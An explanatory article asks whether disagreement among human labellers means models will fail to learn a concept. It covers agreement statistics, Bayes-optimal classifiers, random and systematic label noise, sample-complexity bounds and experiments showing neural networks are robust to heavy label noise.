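# Is human disagreement about a concept evidence that models will fail to learn it?

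## What disagreement, learning and evidence mean

Many machine-learning models learn a concept from examples that people have labelled. For instance, a company that wants a filter for offensive comments pays people to mark thousands of comments as offensive or inoffensive, and a training program then searches for a rule that reproduces their answers. The people who do this are called labellers, annotators, raters or coders. They often disagree, both about plain words like "tall" and about loaded ones like "harmful". Some researchers treat this disagreement as errors to remove from the data, while others treat it as information worth keeping. A pessimist may take it as a sign that there is nothing definite for the model to learn.

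People can disagree about whether a concept applies even when they follow the same instructions. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), Nakamura, Tan and Yean, three doctoral students in political science, each worked alone from the same codebook (the written instructions for applying a concept) to judge whether sentences counted as moral rhetoric. Among the sentences that divided them, they list one from a political text saying that nobody needs a safety net unless someone has made a high-wire act of the health system and families are about to fall. They list a sentence about new grounds of discrimination in a sex discrimination act among the clear cases.

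It is a short step from such splits to a pessimistic argument about machines:

1. People disagree about whether the concept applies.
2. So their labels carry no stable target for a model to learn.
3. A model learns only from such labels, or from similar human data.
4. So the model will fail to learn the concept.

The usual, shorter form of the argument is that if people cannot agree, a computer will do no better. Boguslav and Cohen, in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance* (2017), collected six papers, some by prominent researchers, that treat agreement between labellers as an upper limit on what a language-processing system can achieve. None of the six cited a source for this, and neither Boguslav and Cohen nor a professional search service could find one.

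Each step needs its own evidence. The first, that people disagree, is true of many concepts, but how much they disagree depends partly on how the question is put to them. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the codebook for one of their hardest tasks, on the domestic politics of foreign adversaries, adding clearer definitions, rules for inclusion and exclusion, and guidance on mixed cases. Agreement among the three labellers rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The labellers had developed the new rules themselves, so some of that gain may come from having thought through the hard cases. But crowd workers randomly assigned to the old or new codebook also labelled better with the new one.

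The step from disagreement to the absence of a target is more doubtful. In learning theory, the right answer can be recoverable even when labels contain random mistakes, and in the philosophy of vagueness, a word with blurred edges may still have a clear core. Large language models count against the third step, because they can apply a codebook without a single labelled example. So does the hypothesis of natural abstractions, according to which many different learners arrive at the same summaries of the world because those summaries help with prediction. But language models are an awkward counterexample. They learned from human writing, and the 13 models that Nakamura and colleagues tested disagreed with one another about three times as much on the texts that divided the labellers as on the rest. The conclusion depends on what "failing" means and on experiments with models in familiar and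 unfamiliar cases.

### From labels to a rule

Supervised learning is training a model on labelled examples. Each example pairs an input x (a comment, an image) with a label y, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels on one set of examples, the training data. Because a model can simply memorize those examples, engineers hold back a second set, the test data, and measure how often the model matches the labels there. They are testing for generalization, which means success on examples the model was not trained on.

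Test labels usually come from the same sort of people as training labels, so a test score measures how well a model's answers match those labels. Label noise, the difference between a dataset's labels and the correct ones, can raise or lower that score without any change in how well the model has learned the concept.

When labellers disagree, even the best possible classifier makes errors. P(y | x) is the probability that a randomly drawn labeller gives label y to input x. The Bayes-optimal classifier picks the y with the largest P(y | x) for every x, and no rule makes fewer errors on average. If 70% of the relevant population would call the safety-net sentence moral rhetoric, the Bayes-optimal classifier answers yes and disagrees with a randomly drawn labeller 30% of the time. More data cannot reduce that 30%, because it comes from disagreement among the labellers. An engineer who saw only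 the score could easily conclude that the model had failed to learn, even though it had found the most common answer.

Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* that machine-learning practice has long assumed one true label for each item. Such a "hard" label records the safety-net sentence as 1 or 0, while a soft label could record it as 0.7. A distributional label would replace the 0.7 with a curve over possible values, which is wider when the 0.7 is less certain. The second step of the pessimistic argument relies heavily on the assumption of hard labels, because a 70–30 split looks like a missing target to someone who expects a single answer.

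### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which two labellers give the same label. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008), illustrate it with two labellers, A and B, who sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information:

| | A: statement | A: request | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: statement | 20 | 20 | 40 |
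| B: request | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 20 + 50 utterances, so percent agreement is 0.70. Some of that is luck. A answers "statement" 30% of the time and B 40%, so if both had labelled blindly at those rates, they would have agreed on "statement" for 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 of the items and on "request" for 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, which makes 0.54 in all. Cohen's kappa divides the agreement beyond luck by the most that luck left open:

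kappa = (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.16 / 0.46 ≈ 0.35

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − Do/De, where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of labellers and with missing labels, and on an ordered scale it can treat small differences as less serious than large ones. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two observers label ten items as 0 or 1 and differ on four, so Do is 0.4. Their twenty labels consist of fourteen 0s and six 1s. De is the probability that two labels drawn at random from those twenty differ, which is 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19), or about 0.442. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.4/0.442, or about 0.095, which means that the observers agreed only slightly more than expected by chance, even though they gave the same label to six of the ten items.

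When one label is rare, correcting for chance can give a low score even if labellers usually agree. If 95% of utterances are statements, two labellers who answer at random at that rate will agree about 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²), so 90% raw agreement is slightly worse than chance. When Nakamura and colleagues judged whether texts dealt with commercial issues, pairs of them agreed 90% of the time on average, but alpha was only 0.372. On fiscal policy they agreed 88% of the time, and alpha was 0.734. The difference comes from how common each label was. The figures imply that about 9% of the labels in the commercial task were positive, while the labels in the fiscal task split roughly two to one. With 100 texts and so few positives, changing a single label can change alpha substantially.

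Lopsided labels are common in AI safety work. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) gives the example of a question about refusal whose answer is almost always "no". Alpha and kappa can then be low even though the LLM judges usually agree. So a low alpha for "harmful" may reflect a shortage of harmful items in the sample more than disagreement about what is harmful. High values can also mislead, since two observers can share a prejudice and both be wrong, as Artstein and Poesio point out.

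### Why labellers split

Suppose two of three labellers call the safety-net sentence moral rhetoric and the third does not. We can't tell why from the count alone. The third labeller may have misread the sentence or lost concentration, which would be a random mistake. Or they may use "moral" only for explicit talk of right and wrong and would keep rejecting similar sentences, which would be a systematic difference between labellers.

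Labellers may also disagree when none of them has slipped or has a peculiar habit. The sentence may be a borderline case, where the word neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, even when everyone knows all the relevant facts. Or the labellers may disagree about what the word means. If one holds that any appeal to the care of families is moral, and another that moral rhetoric has to invoke a principle, reading the sentence more closely will not settle the dispute. A concept is contested when its users dispute its correct meaning or standard, as they do with "fair".

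Researchers have also sorted the causes of disagreement in other ways, often by what would fix them. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects. They distinguish five causes: error (the labeller did not follow the instructions), ambiguity (the instructions leave the answer open), impossibility (the item holds too little information), subjectivity (the answer depends on the labeller's values or beliefs) and identity (the wrong kind of labeller did the work, such as an AI system on a task meant to record human preferences).

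Ambiguity and impossibility are easy to confuse with borderline cases. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives an example of each. In the example of ambiguity, a sentence begins "Berlin decided", and one labeller may mark Berlin as a place and another as an organization. One more rule in the codebook would settle it. In the example of impossibility, whether a text with a reclaimed slur is hate speech depends on who wrote it, which the labellers don't know. Neither case is borderline in the strict sense, because the disagreement disappears once someone supplies the rule or the fact. A new rule would also stop labellers from disagreeing over "fair", but other people would still argue about whether it was the right rule.

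Asking the same person again, as *Consistency is Key* (2023) does, can partly separate the causes of disagreement, because a stable difference should recur more reliably than a slip. The test is imperfect, since an honest labeller may also waver over a borderline case, and few papers use it. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 56 papers that report it, out of more than 80,000 in the main archive of computational linguistics. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works, cite a finding that labellers contradict themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks. On ordered scales, the size of the gap between labels can also help identify the cause. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) separates distant errors from adjacent ones, which usually reflect a minor disagreement about where one category ends and the next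 begins.

How much of the disagreement is plain error varies by task, but error seems to account for less than half of it when people compare AI answers. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets of these preferences. Over 30% of the examples contained disagreement, and pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those. A theory that covers only random mistakes would therefore leave most of the disagreement in these datasets unexplained.

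### What counts as having learned the concept

"Learn", like "disagree", can mean several things. A model might match the majority, saying yes wherever most labellers would. Or it might match the label distribution, which is the share of a population of labellers who would give each label, and return 0.7 for the safety-net sentence. A model that says yes to that sentence with complete confidence matches the majority perfectly but the distribution badly. Xu and Jurgens find that the field is moving towards predicting distributions, and some models also predict how each labeller would answer.

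Majorities and distributions both describe what people say, but often people's answers matter only as evidence of something else. When doctors label scans, for example, the question is whether the patient has the disease. A model has then learned the concept if it matches the truth behind the labels, and it could in principle do so better than the doctors. This is hard to check when nobody can observe the truth. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) offers a theory that puts an upper bound on the labellers' average accuracy and a lower bound on the model's accuracy. If the model's lower bound is above the labellers' upper bound, the model is more accurate than the average labeller, even though the true labels are unknown. People dispute whether "offensive" or "moral rhetoric" has any such truth behind it, so this standard does not fit every concept.

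A model might also match both the labels and the truth on familiar examples but go wrong elsewhere. Once a model is deployed, the standard that matters most is whether it applies a concept correctly in unfamiliar situations. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Bruna and colleagues, 2024) describes an image classifier that attached the word "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf photographs. This could have happened even if every label had been correct and unanimous, because the examples would still have left open whether "wolf" meant the animal or the snow.

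Having a concept is also different from acting on it. Researchers can find, for instance, that a language model internally relates "man" to "king" much as it relates "woman" to "queen". Rane and colleagues caution that such findings do not guarantee that the model uses the concepts as people do. A chatbot could have an internal signal that accurately identifies harmful requests and still comply with them. Anyone who judged it by its answers alone would wrongly conclude that it had not learned what "harmful" means.

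### Disagreement as evidence of failure

An observation is evidence for a hypothesis if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio expresses how strong the evidence is:

likelihood ratio = P(observation | hypothesis true) / P(observation | hypothesis false)

Multiplying the prior odds of the hypothesis by this ratio gives the odds after the observation, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

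Here the hypothesis is that a model will fail to learn a concept, and the observation is low agreement among labellers. In an invented example, models fail to learn 300 of 1,000 concepts, so the prior probability of failure is 0.3. Agreement is low for 60% of the 300 failures (180 concepts) and 40% of the 700 successes (280 concepts), which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If we know only that agreement on a concept is low, the probability of failure rises to 180/(180 + 280), or about 0.39. High agreement would instead lower it to 120/(120 + 420), or about 0.22.

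With these numbers, low agreement is evidence that a model will fail to learn a concept, but the model is still more likely to succeed than fail. For the chance of failure to exceed 0.8, low agreement would have to be about ten times as common among failures as among successes.

Published results suggest a ratio somewhat above 1. Across the systems that Boguslav and Cohen examined, higher agreement among labellers went with higher system performance, with a rank correlation of 0.513. But they gathered the papers while looking for systems that beat human agreement, so the sample is far from random. Agreement and measured performance also depend on the same labels, so frequent labelling mistakes lower both, even for a model that has the concept exactly right.

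Reidsma and Carletta used a simulation in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008) to distinguish a model's measured score from its real one. They generated 3,000 artificial items, each with one feature and one of five labels, so they knew every correct answer. They then corrupted the labels as a fallible labeller might, trained a neural network on 2,000 of the corrupted items, and scored it on the other 1,000 against both the corrupted labels and the true ones. They repeated this for 200 levels of corruption, from a kappa of 0 to 1, and for eight strengths of the link between feature and label.

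With random corruption, the network scored higher against the truth than against the corrupted labels. It could ignore the mistakes even at very low kappa because they contained no pattern to learn. The result reversed when the simulated labeller overused one of the five labels. The network learned this bias, and at low kappa its score against the corrupted labels overstated its real performance. Computational linguists commonly treat data with a kappa of 0.8 as good and data with a kappa of 0.67 to 0.8 as tolerable. The inflated scores appeared within the tolerable range when the link between feature and label was moderate or strong, and even above 0.8 when it was weak. The simulation was very simple, with one feature and five labels, and real labellers make both kinds of error. Still, in the simulation, the score at a given kappa could understate or overstate the model's real performance,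 depending on the kind of error.

This is why no single likelihood ratio fits all disagreement. If the splits are mostly random and examples are plentiful, models should succeed nearly as often with low agreement as with high, and the ratio falls towards 1. If labellers share a bias, agreement can be high while the model learns the wrong thing, and low agreement might even be mildly reassuring. For borderline cases, the ratio depends on what counts as learning. A steady 70–30 split is part of what a model must learn if it has to match the label distribution, but if it has to return the one right answer, the split may mean that there isn't one. Where people dispute what the concept means, someone has to choose a standard before anyone can count the failures.

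## Random mistakes in labels

*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) introduced a simple mathematical model of random mistakes in labels. Its example is a customs official learning to recognize smugglers on sight. During training, inspectors search every traveller and report who was smuggling, but they sometimes miss hidden goods or blame someone whose luggage a stranger has used. In the model, every label starts out correct and then flips with probability eta, the noise rate, independently of the other labels. Eta is the same for every traveller, so the model leaves out mistakes that are more likely for some travellers than for others.

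Eta has to be below one half, because at one half the labels contain no information about who is a smuggler, and above it they fit the opposite concept better than the right one. Even one flipped label can leave no rule that fits every example, so looking for such a rule, the most obvious way to learn, can fail. Angluin and Laird instead choose the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels.

### Why the best rule stays the best

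Suppose a rule has a real error rate of e. It disagrees with a noisy label if the rule is wrong and the label is right, which has probability e(1 − eta), or if the rule is right and the label is wrong, which has probability (1 − e)eta. Together:

measured error = e(1 − eta) + (1 − e)eta = eta + (1 − 2 eta)e

Since 1 − 2 eta is positive, a rule with a lower real error also has a lower measured error. With eta at 0.3, rules with real error rates of 0%, 5% and 20% have measured error rates of 30%, 32% and 38%, which are higher and closer together but in the same order. Diochnos (2026) points out in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* that this holds even when none of the available rules is perfect.

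The same algebra works for a single item. Let p be the probability that the correct label is yes, given everything the model can observe about the item. In *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015), the corresponding probability for a noisy label is eta + (1 − 2 eta)p. Subtracting one half gives:

noisy p − 1/2 = (1 − 2 eta)(p − 1/2)

The noise narrows the gap between the two labels' probabilities, but it never changes which label is more probable for any item. The Bayes-optimal classifier is therefore the same with and without the noise.

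Random mistakes do change the probabilities, which matters to anyone who needs more than a yes or no. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) shows that one half is the only cut-off such mistakes leave unchanged. An engineer who wants to block every comment with more than a 20% chance of being harmful would need a cut-off of 0.38 if 30% of the labels were flipped at random. Mistakes are also a problem when a model has to match the label distribution, because a 70–30 split produced entirely by mistakes looks just like a real difference of opinion.

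Reward models learn to score AI answers from people's choices between pairs of answers, and random mistakes in those choices can compress the differences between scores in the same way. A common method treats the difference between two scores as the log-odds that people will prefer the first answer. If careful people would choose it 95% of the time, the difference should be about 2.9. If 30% of the choices flip at random, the share falls to 68% and the difference to about 0.75, so the first answer still scores higher, but by much less than it should.

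### The price in data

Learning from noisy labels takes more examples because noise brings the scores of good and bad rules closer together. Flipping each binary label with probability eta multiplies the gap between two rules' scores by 1 − 2 eta. The error in an estimated score falls only with the square root of the number of examples, so detecting the smaller gap equally reliably takes about 1/(1 − 2 eta)² times as many examples.

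Angluin and Laird turned this into a guarantee. Suppose there are N candidate rules and one of them is correct. In the version that Diochnos gives, the learner needs at least

m = 2 ln(2N/delta) / (epsilon² (1 − 2 eta)²)

examples. The rule that disagrees with the fewest labels then has a real error rate below epsilon, with probability at least 1 − delta. The proof starts from the gap between the correct rule, whose measured error is eta, and any unacceptable rule, whose measured error is at least eta + epsilon(1 − 2 eta). If the sample is large enough to estimate every rule's measured error to within half that gap, no unacceptable rule can come out ahead. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sampling error, gives the number of examples that keeps the risk of a worse estimate below delta/N for each rule, and over N rules those risks add up to at most delta.

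With 1,000 candidate rules and both epsilon and delta at 0.05, the formula requires about 8,500 examples when there is almost no noise and about 53,000 when eta is 0.3. Both figures are higher than necessary, since Laird derived a tighter bound that grows with 1/epsilon instead of 1/epsilon². But the noise factor seems unavoidable. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves that, for sufficiently rich sets of rules, even a learner with quantum access to the examples needs a number of examples that grows with 1/(1 − 2 eta)².

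Learning doesn't require knowing the noise rate eta in advance. The correct rule disagrees with a share eta of the labels and no rule is expected to do better, so the lowest disagreement in a large sample is a good estimate of eta. Angluin and Laird's procedure starts with a guessed upper bound of 1/4 and raises it to 3/8, 7/16 and so on, drawing a larger sample each time, until the lowest observed disagreement is safely below the bound.

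### Low agreement with the right answer intact

Suppose half the items are truly offensive and each labeller independently gets 30% of them wrong. Two labellers are both right on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the items and both wrong on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so they agree on 58%. Chance alone would give 50%, so kappa is 0.08/0.5 = 0.16, far below the usual minimum of 0.67. Yet the optimal rule is the same as it would be with perfect labels, though finding it takes about 1/0.4² = 6.25 times as many labels. A perfect rule would match 70% of the labels, which is higher than the 58% agreement between labellers.

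With two equally common classes and purely random flips, kappa equals (1 − 2 eta)², so the amount of data needed grows as 1/kappa. A kappa of 0.8 requires 25% more labels than perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0.67 requires about 50% more. Even a kappa of 0.27, roughly where Nakamura and colleagues' labellers began on the politics of foreign adversaries, would require only 3.7 times as many labels if the classes were balanced and all the disagreement came from random mistakes.

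When one class is rare, 1/kappa overstates how much noise multiplies the number of labels needed. If 5% of comments are truly harmful and labellers flip 5% of all labels, kappa is only about 0.45, but the number of labels needed rises by a factor of just 1.23.

In *When Annotators Disagree*, Bucarelli, Purificato and colleagues (2026) estimate noise rates from the agreement between labellers, then use them to adjust training. In the balanced two-label case, their estimate reduces to eta = (1 − √kappa)/2, which gives 0.3 for a kappa of 0.16. They cite a survey in which 8% to 38.5% of the labels in some real-world datasets were wrong. If those errors were all random flips between two labels, making up for them would take about 1.4 times as many labels at 8% and about 19 times as many at 38.5%. The method assumes that labellers make mistakes independently and at the same rates, and that the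 share of each class is known. Shared mistakes would make the estimated noise rate too low.

One way to reduce random mistakes is to ask several people and take the majority label. At a noise rate of 0.3, a majority of three labellers is right about 78% of the time, and a majority of eleven about 92%. The majority labels from two panels of eleven would agree at a kappa of about 0.71, compared with only 0.16 for any two individual labellers.

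But if unlabelled items are plentiful, voting on all of them wastes labels. Eleven votes per item still leave about 8% noise, which raises the number of items needed by a factor of 1.4, so voting takes about 15 times as many labels as a perfect labeller would need. Labelling more items once each takes 6.25 times as many. Heinecke and Reyzin (2019), in *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise*, also find that voting on everything takes slightly more labels. They propose voting on a small set of items, using the results to identify the most accurate workers, and having those workers label everything else once.

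### When one mistake is more common than the other

Labellers may miss offensive comments more often than they flag harmless ones. If they miss 40% of the offensive comments and wrongly flag 10% of the rest, Menon and colleagues' formula for the probability that a comment receives the label "offensive" becomes:

noisy p = 0.6p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.5p

The probability that a comment is labelled offensive exceeds one half only when p, the probability that it is offensive, is above 0.8. This moves the decision boundary, so a filter trained on plenty of such labels will let through comments that are 70% likely to be offensive. The filter will still flag clear cases, because a comment that is certainly offensive gets that label 60% of the time. If labellers missed 60% of offensive comments instead of 40%, the filter would flag nothing.

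The damage from lopsided mistakes depends on how many comments are uncertain. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives a formula from earlier work for when both error rates are below one half. With rates of 40% and 10%, the error can rise to four times that of the best possible classifier. If the observable features settle a concept completely, the best classifier makes no errors, so four times its error is still zero and lopsided mistakes do no lasting harm.

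We can undo the shift as long as the two error rates add up to less than one. The simplest way is to move the cut-off. A comment with p at 0.5 has a noisy probability of 0.35, so the filter should flag every comment with a noisy probability above 0.35.

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, correct the loss instead, which is the penalty that the training program minimizes. Let L(yes) be the penalty that a model's answer would receive if the label were "offensive", and L(no) the penalty if it were "inoffensive". With a miss rate of m and a false-alarm rate of f, the corrected penalties are:

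- for the label "offensive", ((1 − f)L(yes) − m L(no)) / (1 − m − f)
- for the label "inoffensive", ((1 − m)L(no) − f L(yes)) / (1 − m − f)

With m at 0.4 and f at 0.1, the two penalties are 1.8 L(yes) − 0.8 L(no) and 1.2 L(no) − 0.2 L(yes). A truly offensive comment gets the first penalty 60% of the time and the second 40% of the time. The L(no) terms cancel, so the average is L(yes), the same penalty as if the label had always been correct. For harmless comments, the L(yes) terms cancel and the average is L(no).

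Natarajan and colleagues' methods reached over 88% accuracy on an artificial dataset with 40% of its labels corrupted. But the correction needs good estimates of both error rates, m and f, and when these add up to nearly one, dividing by 1 − m − f magnifies sampling error. Changing the loss also means changing the training program, which *Learning from Noisy Labels with No Change to the Training Process* aims to avoid.

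### When the training method fails

Even when the labels contain enough information to identify the rule, a practical program may not find it. Angluin and Laird proved that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements with the labels is NP-complete, even for rules that just list the features an item must have. No known method solves every problem of that kind efficiently. For some families of rules, their program can still find a good rule by testing the parts of a rule separately, without having to find the one with the fewest disagreements.

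Most training programs minimize a smoother penalty instead of the number of errors. The penalty is often convex, so the search cannot get stuck in a false low point. But the usual convex penalties keep growing as a model contradicts a label more confidently, so a few flipped labels far from the boundary can shift the whole rule towards fitting them.

In van Rooyen and colleagues' version of a theorem by Long and Servedio, random flips can make a program that minimizes a standard convex penalty do no better than guessing, even when the program is looking for a straight line and one separates the correctly labelled data perfectly. The result covers many forms of boosting, a technique that combines simple rules and gives extra weight to the examples that earlier rules got wrong. Boosting keeps adding weight to a mislabelled example because the example keeps looking like a mistake.

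This is a worst case, and there are several ways out. Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2014), in *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise*, show that random noise is harmless if the penalties for the two possible labels always add up to a constant C. The average penalty on a noisy label is then

(1 − eta)L(correct) + eta L(wrong) = (1 − 2 eta)L(correct) + eta C

which has the same form as the equation for measured error, and so keeps the rules in order. Counting errors meets this condition, as do some smoother penalties that level off for confident mistakes. None of the standard convex penalties does. Van Rooyen and colleagues found an unusual convex one that works, and proved that strong regularization, which keeps a model's internal numbers small, makes most standard methods robust too. Another way out is to search a richer set of rules, at the cost of more data. Priebe and colleagues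 note that even AdaBoost, a well-known boosting program, tolerates heavy random noise if its simple rules are varied enough and training stops early.

### Memorization and massive noise

Deep neural networks can learn such a wide range of rules that they can memorize mistakes in their training labels. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed in 2017 that standard image networks could fit completely random training labels. Memorizing mistakes can hurt performance on new cases. An extreme example is a program that gives each new item the label of its nearest training example. At a noise rate of 0.3, it copies a wrong label about 30% of the time, however much data it has, because it relies on one label instead of the most common label among several neighbours.

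Networks often learn the real pattern first. Priebe and colleagues quote a finding that correctly labelled examples dominate early training and wrong labels take over later, which is why stopping early can help. They also prove that some deep networks don't need early stopping if the data are unlimited. Their theorem applies to consistent networks, meaning those whose estimated label probabilities converge on the true ones as data accumulate. With K classes and mistakes spread evenly over the wrong ones, such a network approaches the Bayes-optimal classifier as long as the noise rate is below (K − 1)/K. For ten classes the limit is 90%, the point at which the correct label is no more common than any other. The theorem doesn't cover how a given network will do on a finite dataset, and whether very large networks are consistent depends on details such as how long they are trained.

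The best-known experiments on extreme noise are from 2017, well before today's large language models. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images, added more and more randomly labelled ones, and tested the trained networks on clean labels.

| Dataset | Random labels per clean label | Accuracy of the best network |
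|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of object) | 10 | 85% |
| ImageNet (many kinds of object) | 5 | 70% (correct class among five guesses) |

In the MNIST case, only about 11 labels in 101 were correct, barely more than the 10% expected by chance. The type of network mattered a good deal, since the simplest one reached only about 40% accuracy on the same data. But the design made the task easier than in most earlier studies, which replaced correct labels with wrong ones, so that more noise also meant fewer correct examples. Here the number of correct examples stayed the same, and Rolnick and colleagues found that losing correct examples lowers accuracy more than adding randomly labeled ones.

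They also measured how much extra data noisier labels require. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, a network needed about 2,000 clean labels when there were 10 random labels for each clean one, and about 10,000 when there were 50. Counting the random labels, the total rose from 22,000 examples to 510,000, a factor of about 23. This is close to what the theory predicts. The correct label's lead over any particular wrong one falls from 1/11 to 1/51, and if the number of examples needed grows with the inverse square of the lead, as it does in the two-label case, the total should rise by a factor of about 21.5. These are only two points from one easy dataset, but they suggest that the rule of thumb also holds outside the simple model it came from.

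Rolnick and colleagues suggest that random labels largely cancel out because they push the network's internal numbers in conflicting directions, while correct labels push them consistently in one direction. Larger batches, which average over more examples before each adjustment, made the networks more robust to wrong labels. Clean labels were still always better than the same number of noisy ones.

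Finally, the researchers made the mistakes less random by making one wrong class more likely than the others for each correct class, with 20 noisy labels for every clean one. Accuracy stayed close to its level with evenly spread mistakes as long as the correct class remained slightly more common than the most likely wrong one. It dropped only when the two were about equally common, because the labels then gave no indication of which was right.

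## Systematic differences between labellers and mistakes they share

In Angluin and Laird's model, every item has the same chance of a wrong label, but in real data that chance depends on the item, the labeller, or both. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives the example of a blurry X-ray, which people mislabel more easily than a clear one. Some labellers also make mistakes that others don't.

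Menon and colleagues prove that if the noise rate varies between items but stays below one half for every item, the best classifier is the same as with clean labels. But a model may be further from that classifier than its score on noisy labels suggests. A model's excess error is its error rate minus that of the best possible classifier. If r is the highest noise rate of any item, the excess error on correct labels can be up to 1/(1 − 2r) times the excess error on noisy labels. With r at 0.45, a model within 1 percentage point of the best score on noisy labels could be as much as 10 points from the best on correct ones.

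Uneven noise also means no single adjusted cut-off works for every item. To block comments with more than a 20% chance of being harmful, the cut-off must be 0.26 where the noise rate is 0.1 and 0.44 where it is 0.4.

The effect of a labeller's repeated mistake depends on which items they label and whether other labellers make the same mistake. Suppose three people share the work, and one of them always marks sarcastic insults as inoffensive while the other two get everything right. If each comment goes to one of the three at random, about a third of the labels on sarcastic insults are wrong, and the correct label is still the most common. If that person labels all the sarcastic insults, or if a second labeller makes the same mistake, the most common label is wrong, and a model trained on those labels will learn that sarcastic insults are inoffensive.

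### Relative signal strength

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, measure how much the noisy labels reveal about the best answer for each item. With two labels, p is again the probability that the correct label is yes, and noisy p the same for the label in the dataset. The margin is the distance of either probability from one half. Relative signal strength is the noisy margin divided by the clean one:

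signal = (noisy p − 1/2) / (p − 1/2)

The signal counts as zero if the ratio is negative, which happens when the most common label differs from the one most likely to be correct. If labels are flipped purely at random at a noise rate of eta, the signal is 1 − 2 eta for every item, or 0.4 when eta is 0.3. The signal can exceed 1, for example when all labellers give the more likely label to an item whose correct label is uncertain.

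With more than two labels, Zhu and colleagues divide the best label's lead over each rival in the noisy data by its lead in the clean data. The signal is the smallest of these ratios. If the correct label is certain, its lead over each rival in the clean data is 1. If labellers choose it 60% of the time and the other two labels 30% and 10% of the time, the signal is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3.

A strong signal makes it easier to find the best answer, but it doesn't mean that the label shares in the data are close to the correct probabilities. In another of their examples, the correct probabilities for three labels are 5%, 70% and 25%. A dataset with shares of 10%, 60% and 30% is much closer to these than one with 25%, 70% and 5%, but its signal is slightly weaker (0.67 against 0.69).

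### What more data can fix

Choose a threshold t for the signal, and let q be the share of items with a signal of t or less. For any classifier,

real excess error ≤ q + (excess error on noisy labels) / t

The two-label case shows why. If an item has a clean margin of m, giving the worse answer adds 2m to the expected error on correct labels and 2m times the signal to the expected error on noisy ones. When the signal is above t, the added error on correct labels is therefore less than 1/t times the added error on noisy labels. For the other items, good performance on the noisy labels may be no guide to performance on the correct ones. But the added error on an item can't exceed 1, so together these items add at most q.

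Now suppose the learner ignores the noise and picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. Let n be the number of examples and V a measure of how varied the available rules are. If those rules include the best one for the noisy labels, then, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors,

expected excess error ≤ q + (1/t)√(V/n)

Zhu and colleagues also prove a lower bound. With K possible labels and some constant c, every learning method faces at least one problem of this kind where

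expected excess error ≥ (1 − 1/K)q + c/(t√n)

The first term arises because the labels on the weak-signal items could be the same whatever the correct answers are, which leaves the learner to guess among K answers. With two labels, guessing is wrong half the time, so the term is q/2. The two bounds are close enough that, in the worst case, no method can do much better than ignoring the noise unless it has other information about the correct labels.

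More data shrinks only the second term of each bound. Halving the threshold t quadruples the number of examples the learner needs to keep that term the same, so a weak signal slows learning. But with enough data, the learner can find the right answer from even a very weak signal. The share of items with no signal at all, where the most common label is wrong, sets a floor that more labels of the same kind cannot lower.

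How fast the error approaches the floor depends on how many items have a signal just above zero. If every nonzero signal is at least some fixed size, halving the part of the bound above the floor takes about four times as many examples. If the share of items with a signal between zero and t grows in proportion to t, halving it takes about sixteen times as many.

### Two datasets with opposite problems

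Two invented datasets show how poorly agreement between labellers can predict whether a model will learn a concept. In both, every item has a definite correct answer, which is yes for half the items and no for the other half. In dataset A, labellers split 70 to 30 on every item and the majority is always right. In dataset B, labellers are unanimous on every item but wrong on 20% of them, and the errors are split evenly between yes and no items.

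| | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two labellers | 58% | 100% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.16 | 1 |
| Signal | 0.4 on every item | 1 on 80% of items, 0 on 20% |
| Real error of a model that learns the most common label | 0% | 20% |
| That model's score against a single labeller | 70% | 100% |

B has higher agreement and a higher test score, but only A leads to a correct model. Asking more people helps with A, because majority votes remove most of the mistakes, but not with B, where every extra person makes the same mistake as the others. A model that got everything right would score only 80% on B's labels, less than a model that copied the mistakes.

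The 20% error in B depends on the model being able to recognize the items that people get wrong, as it could if everyone misread sarcasm. Suppose instead that a software fault had switched the labels on the same random fifth of the items in every labeller's file. Agreement would still be perfect, but the content of the items would not predict the mistakes, which would act like random noise at a rate of 0.2. A model that learned general patterns instead of memorizing items could overcome this noise.

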